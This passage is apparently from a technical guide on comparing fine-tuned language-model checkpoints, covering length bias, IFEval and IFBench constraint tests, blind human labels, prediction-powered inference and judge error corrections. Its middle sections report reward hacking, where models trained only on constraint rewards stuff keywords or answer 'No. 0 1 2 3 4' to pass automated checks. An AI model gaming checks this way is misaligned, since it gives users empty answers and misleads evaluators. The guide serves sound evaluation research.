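| Normal | Detailed | 280 / 290 | 51% |
| Concise | Normal | 190 / 200 | 50% |

Here, adding one line to the prompt gives the first checkpoint almost all of the gain that fine-tuning gave the second. If the last two win rates were 57% and 56%, length would explain little of the gain. The test is imperfect because these instructions can change an answer's content as well as its length.

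Both checkpoints need exactly the same prompt wording, because small additions can have large side effects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to prompts that asked a model to answer from supplied documents and cite them. Qwen 2.5 7B then passed 9 of 30 tests, down from 26.

### Constraints that a program can verify

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times". The program catches broken word limits that a judge may overlook, and anyone can reproduce the score.

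Developers have trained models for IFEval, which weakens it as a test. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires a response to contain twice as many statements as questions. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, although the tasks were otherwise like IFEval's.

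Harder constraints explain part of that drop, but Pyatkin and colleagues also found that models learn the particular constraints they train on. A model trained on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did consistently worse than a model whose training covered the tested range. If the team's IFEval score rises and its IFBench score doesn't, the second checkpoint has probably learned IFEval's constraints rather than how to follow constraints in general.

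Constraint scores and judged win rates sometimes rise together and sometimes move in opposite directions. Pyatkin and colleagues measured both at several stages of training for Tülu 3 8B, an open model:

| Stage of training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
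| The same, with a reward model's score added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

DPO improved all three scores. Rewarding the model only for meeting constraints then raised both constraint scores but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. Adding a reward model's score to the training signal prevented most of that drop but also eliminated much of the gain on IFBench.

One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

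The same trade-off appears in much newer models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three AI judges rate how well answers to IFBench prompts handled the underlying request. Frontier models that met more of the constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the automated check but got a rating of 2.00 from the judges.

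Yoon and colleagues also trained models in five settings, rewarding them only for meeting constraints. The average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They then added a bonus for answers that were about as probable under the starting model as its own answers to the same request. With the bonus, the constraint score rose less, to 34.6, but quality was 4.59.

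Some loss of quality may be unavoidable because IFBench-style constraints can be strange. One example is a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, and the best summary is unlikely to have that form. Both studies also relied on AI judges, which may mark down short or plain answers that people would accept. Even allowing for both problems, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is a bad answer.

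Fine-tuning can make a model's answers better liked without raising its constraint scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a selected subset of data improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit constraints. Training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval results.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who ranked 23 models by combining IFEval with AlignEval, their test of models as judges. That ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's. Differences in general ability can produce such a correlation, but one round of fine-tuning can raise constraint scores while lowering win rates, or the reverse. The team should therefore report the two separately. It can also report the share of answers that both meet the constraint and, according to a judge,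 deal with the request, since a model can't raise that share by ignoring either requirement.

An IFBench score near 45% on 300 prompts has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the team should compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt, as it would with win rates.

### A small blind human sample

The team now needs to know whether people prefer the second checkpoint's answers. It should draw prompts at random from the kinds of requests its users make, leaving out any that it used to choose the checkpoint. People then see both checkpoints' answers to each prompt side by side, in random order, with the same formatting and no model names. Their instructions shouldn't mention length, because asking people to favour brevity or detail would influence the result.

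For a given number of labels, it's better to have one person judge each of 400 prompts than two people judge each of 200. Differences between prompts add a lot of uncertainty, and a second opinion on the same prompt doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Having two people judge a few dozen of the prompts is enough to estimate roughly how often people agree.

If the true win rate is near 50%, the standard error with $n$ labels is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 400 labels it is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. The table also shows the smallest preference that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting as statistically significant in a two-sided test. The costs assume 30 cents per comparison, the price AlpacaEval's developers gave.

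| Human labels | 95% margin | True win rate it can reliably detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 64% | $30 |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 57% | $120 |
| 800 | ±3.5 points | 55% | $240 |
| 2,200 | ±2.1 points | 53% | $660 |

Four hundred labels are enough to confirm a clear improvement or to show that a judge is badly wrong, but too few to tell whether people prefer the second checkpoint 52% or 55% of the time. Having experts check facts would cost far more than 30 cents per comparison, but even with a few dozen reviews they could find errors that ordinary readers miss.

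### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

The team has only a few hundred human labels, but it can get thousands of judge verdicts cheaply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how to combine the two in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge gives verdicts on a large set of prompts, and the human labels show how far those verdicts are off on average. Subtracting that error gives the estimate:

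$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde g_i}_{\text{judge, large set}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j - h_j)}_{\text{judge's average error}}$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the judge's verdict on the $i$th of the $N$ prompts without human labels. For the $j$th of the $n$ labelled prompts, $g_j$ is the judge's verdict and $h_j$ is the human verdict. Each verdict is 1 if the second checkpoint wins and 0 if it loses.

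Suppose the judge picks the second checkpoint on 58% of 5,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, which people also labelled, the judge picks it 59% of the time and people pick it 53%. The judge's win rate is 6 points too high on those 400 prompts, so the estimated human win rate on the 5,000 is 58 − 6, or 52%.

This works even if the judge is biased, because the method measures the bias and removes it. The labelled prompts must be a random sample from the same pool as the rest. If the team asked people to label only close calls, the correction would be wrong for the other prompts. The team also shouldn't use the 400 labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those prompts than it is on new ones.

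An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g-h)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N}}$$

If the judge and people agree on 70% of the labelled prompts, their verdicts break down like this:

| | People prefer second | People prefer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers second** | 164 | 72 |
| **Judge prefers first** | 48 | 116 |

The difference $g - h$ is +1 on 72 prompts, −1 on 48 and 0 on the other 280. Its variance is 0.296, which alone gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Including the uncertainty from the 5,000 judge verdicts raises this to 2.8. The human labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. The judge disagrees with people so often that its errors add more noise than its verdicts remove. With these numbers of prompts, the judge would have to agree with people more than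 about 77% of the time for the plain method to help.

The solution is to give the judge less weight:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h - \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{labelled}} - \bar g_{\text{large set}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the human win rate, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a well-chosen one never makes it less precise than the human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give the best value in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*:

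$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, g)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.37. The judge's win rate is 1 point higher on the labelled prompts than on the large set, so the labelled prompts seem to favour the second checkpoint slightly. The method therefore lowers the win rate from human labels by 0.37 points, to 52.6%. The standard error is 2.3 points, which would take about 470 human labels to reach without a judge. The 5,000 judge verdicts save the team about 70 labels, or 21 dollars.

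The 95% interval for the human estimate runs from 48% to 57%, so the team still can't be sure that people prefer the second checkpoint. The judge's result alone, 58% with a standard error of 0.7 points, would have looked much more convincing, but its interval doesn't include the human estimate.

### How much labelling a judge can save

The small saving isn't the fault of this particular method. Dorner and colleagues proved that when verdicts are simply win or lose, no unbiased method that uses the same random samples can be more precise than the optimally weighted one. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the human labels become worth at most

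$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the team's example the limit is 1.19, so 400 labels could never be worth more than about 475.

The next table shows the limit at other levels of agreement. We assume that people and the judge both prefer each checkpoint half the time, so $\rho$ equals twice the agreement minus 1.

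| Agreement with people | Most that 400 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 440 |
| 70% | 476 |
| 80% | 625 |
| 85% | 784 |
| 90% | 1,111 |

The best judges in the study by Frick and colleagues agreed with Arena voters on about 68% of pairs, so the realistic saving is near the top of the table. Agreement can be higher with experts or on pairs with a clear winner. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit on the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it.

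Their best-known result is that a judge can at most double the value of human labels if its agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's score. On a test with right and wrong answers, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The team's judge doesn't meet the condition, because it agrees with people 70% of the time and the second checkpoint's win rate is 53%. The general formula still applies, and here it gives a limit much lower than a factor of two.

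Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can further reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues found that it consistently did so on multiple-choice questions, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

Dorner and colleagues also calculate that a judge agreeing with people on 70% of pairs can overstate or understate the second checkpoint's win rate by as much as 30 points if its errors all favor the same checkpoint.

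Judges remain useful for narrowing twenty checkpoints to two, because human labels would be too slow at that stage. For the final comparison, buying more human labels is usually the simplest way to get a more precise answer.

### Reporting the result

Recent guidance agrees that a judge's raw win rate isn't enough, but researchers differ on how to correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on the judge's two error rates. Applied to the team's comparison, it is

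$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's win rate for the second checkpoint, $q_1$ is how often the judge is right when people prefer the second checkpoint, and $q_0$ is how often it is right when they prefer the first. In the example, $q_1$ is 77% and $q_0$ is 62%, the pattern to expect if the judge favours the second checkpoint's longer answers. The corrected win rate is 50.4%.

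| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 58.0% | 0.7 points |
| People alone, 400 prompts | 53.0% | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 52.0% | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 52.6% | 2.3 points |
| Correction for error rates | 50.4% | 6.1 points |

The correction for error rates is very imprecise here because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is only 0.39. But it doesn't require the labelled prompts to be a random sample of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when people prefer the second checkpoint more often in one set of prompts than in the other, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

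That condition can fail badly when evaluators reuse one model's labels for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Weighted prediction-powered inference, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

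The team should therefore not reuse labels from an earlier checkpoint to correct the judge's scores for a new one. Labelling direct comparisons between the two checkpoints avoids the problem, because those labels measure the judge's errors on that same comparison.

Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human labels were used and which models they covered, which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction. If the judge is poor, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the best result. Commey adds that teams should save the exact versions of their prompts and models.

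The team could report that people preferred the second checkpoint in 53% of 400 blind comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48% to 58%. It could add that the judge, identified by version, preferred that checkpoint on 58% of 5,000 prompts and agreed with people on 70% of the labelled ones. It could also report that the mean answer length rose from 200 to 280 words.

### Reading the results together

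Each row of the table assumes that the change is larger than chance would explain.

| Result for the second checkpoint | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate up, corrected rate flat, answers longer | Most of the judged gain comes with length. Users may or may not want the extra text. | Compare answers of similar length, and ask people. |
| Raw and corrected rates both up | The judge likes something besides length, possibly formatting. | Repeat with an unrelated judge. |
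| Corrected rate up, raw rate flat, answers shorter | The answers may be better for their length, but this depends on the regression. | Check with length-matched answers. |
| Up with one judge, flat with an unrelated one | The gain may reflect one judge's taste or its links to the training data. | Don't claim a general improvement without human labels. |
| Gain disappears when the first checkpoint is asked for detail | A prompt could have produced most of the gain. | Decide whether users want longer answers by default. |
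| Win rate up, IFEval and IFBench down | The judge prefers the answers, but they break more explicit instructions. | Report both, and don't call it better instruction following overall. |
| IFEval up, IFBench flat | The model has probably learned IFEval's constraints. | Test constraints that users actually ask for. |
| IFEval and IFBench up, win rate down | The model may be meeting constraints at the expense of the request. | Read answers that pass the check but lose the comparison. |
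| Training reward up, everything else flat | Training raised its own target, with no sign of better answers. | Look for over-optimisation at earlier checkpoints. |
| Judges favour it, people split about evenly | The judges exaggerate the gain, or it is too small for the sample to detect. | Collect more labels, or claim only that the judges prefer it. |
| People prefer it, including at similar lengths | People like these answers better for reasons other than length. | Check facts separately before claiming the answers are more correct. |
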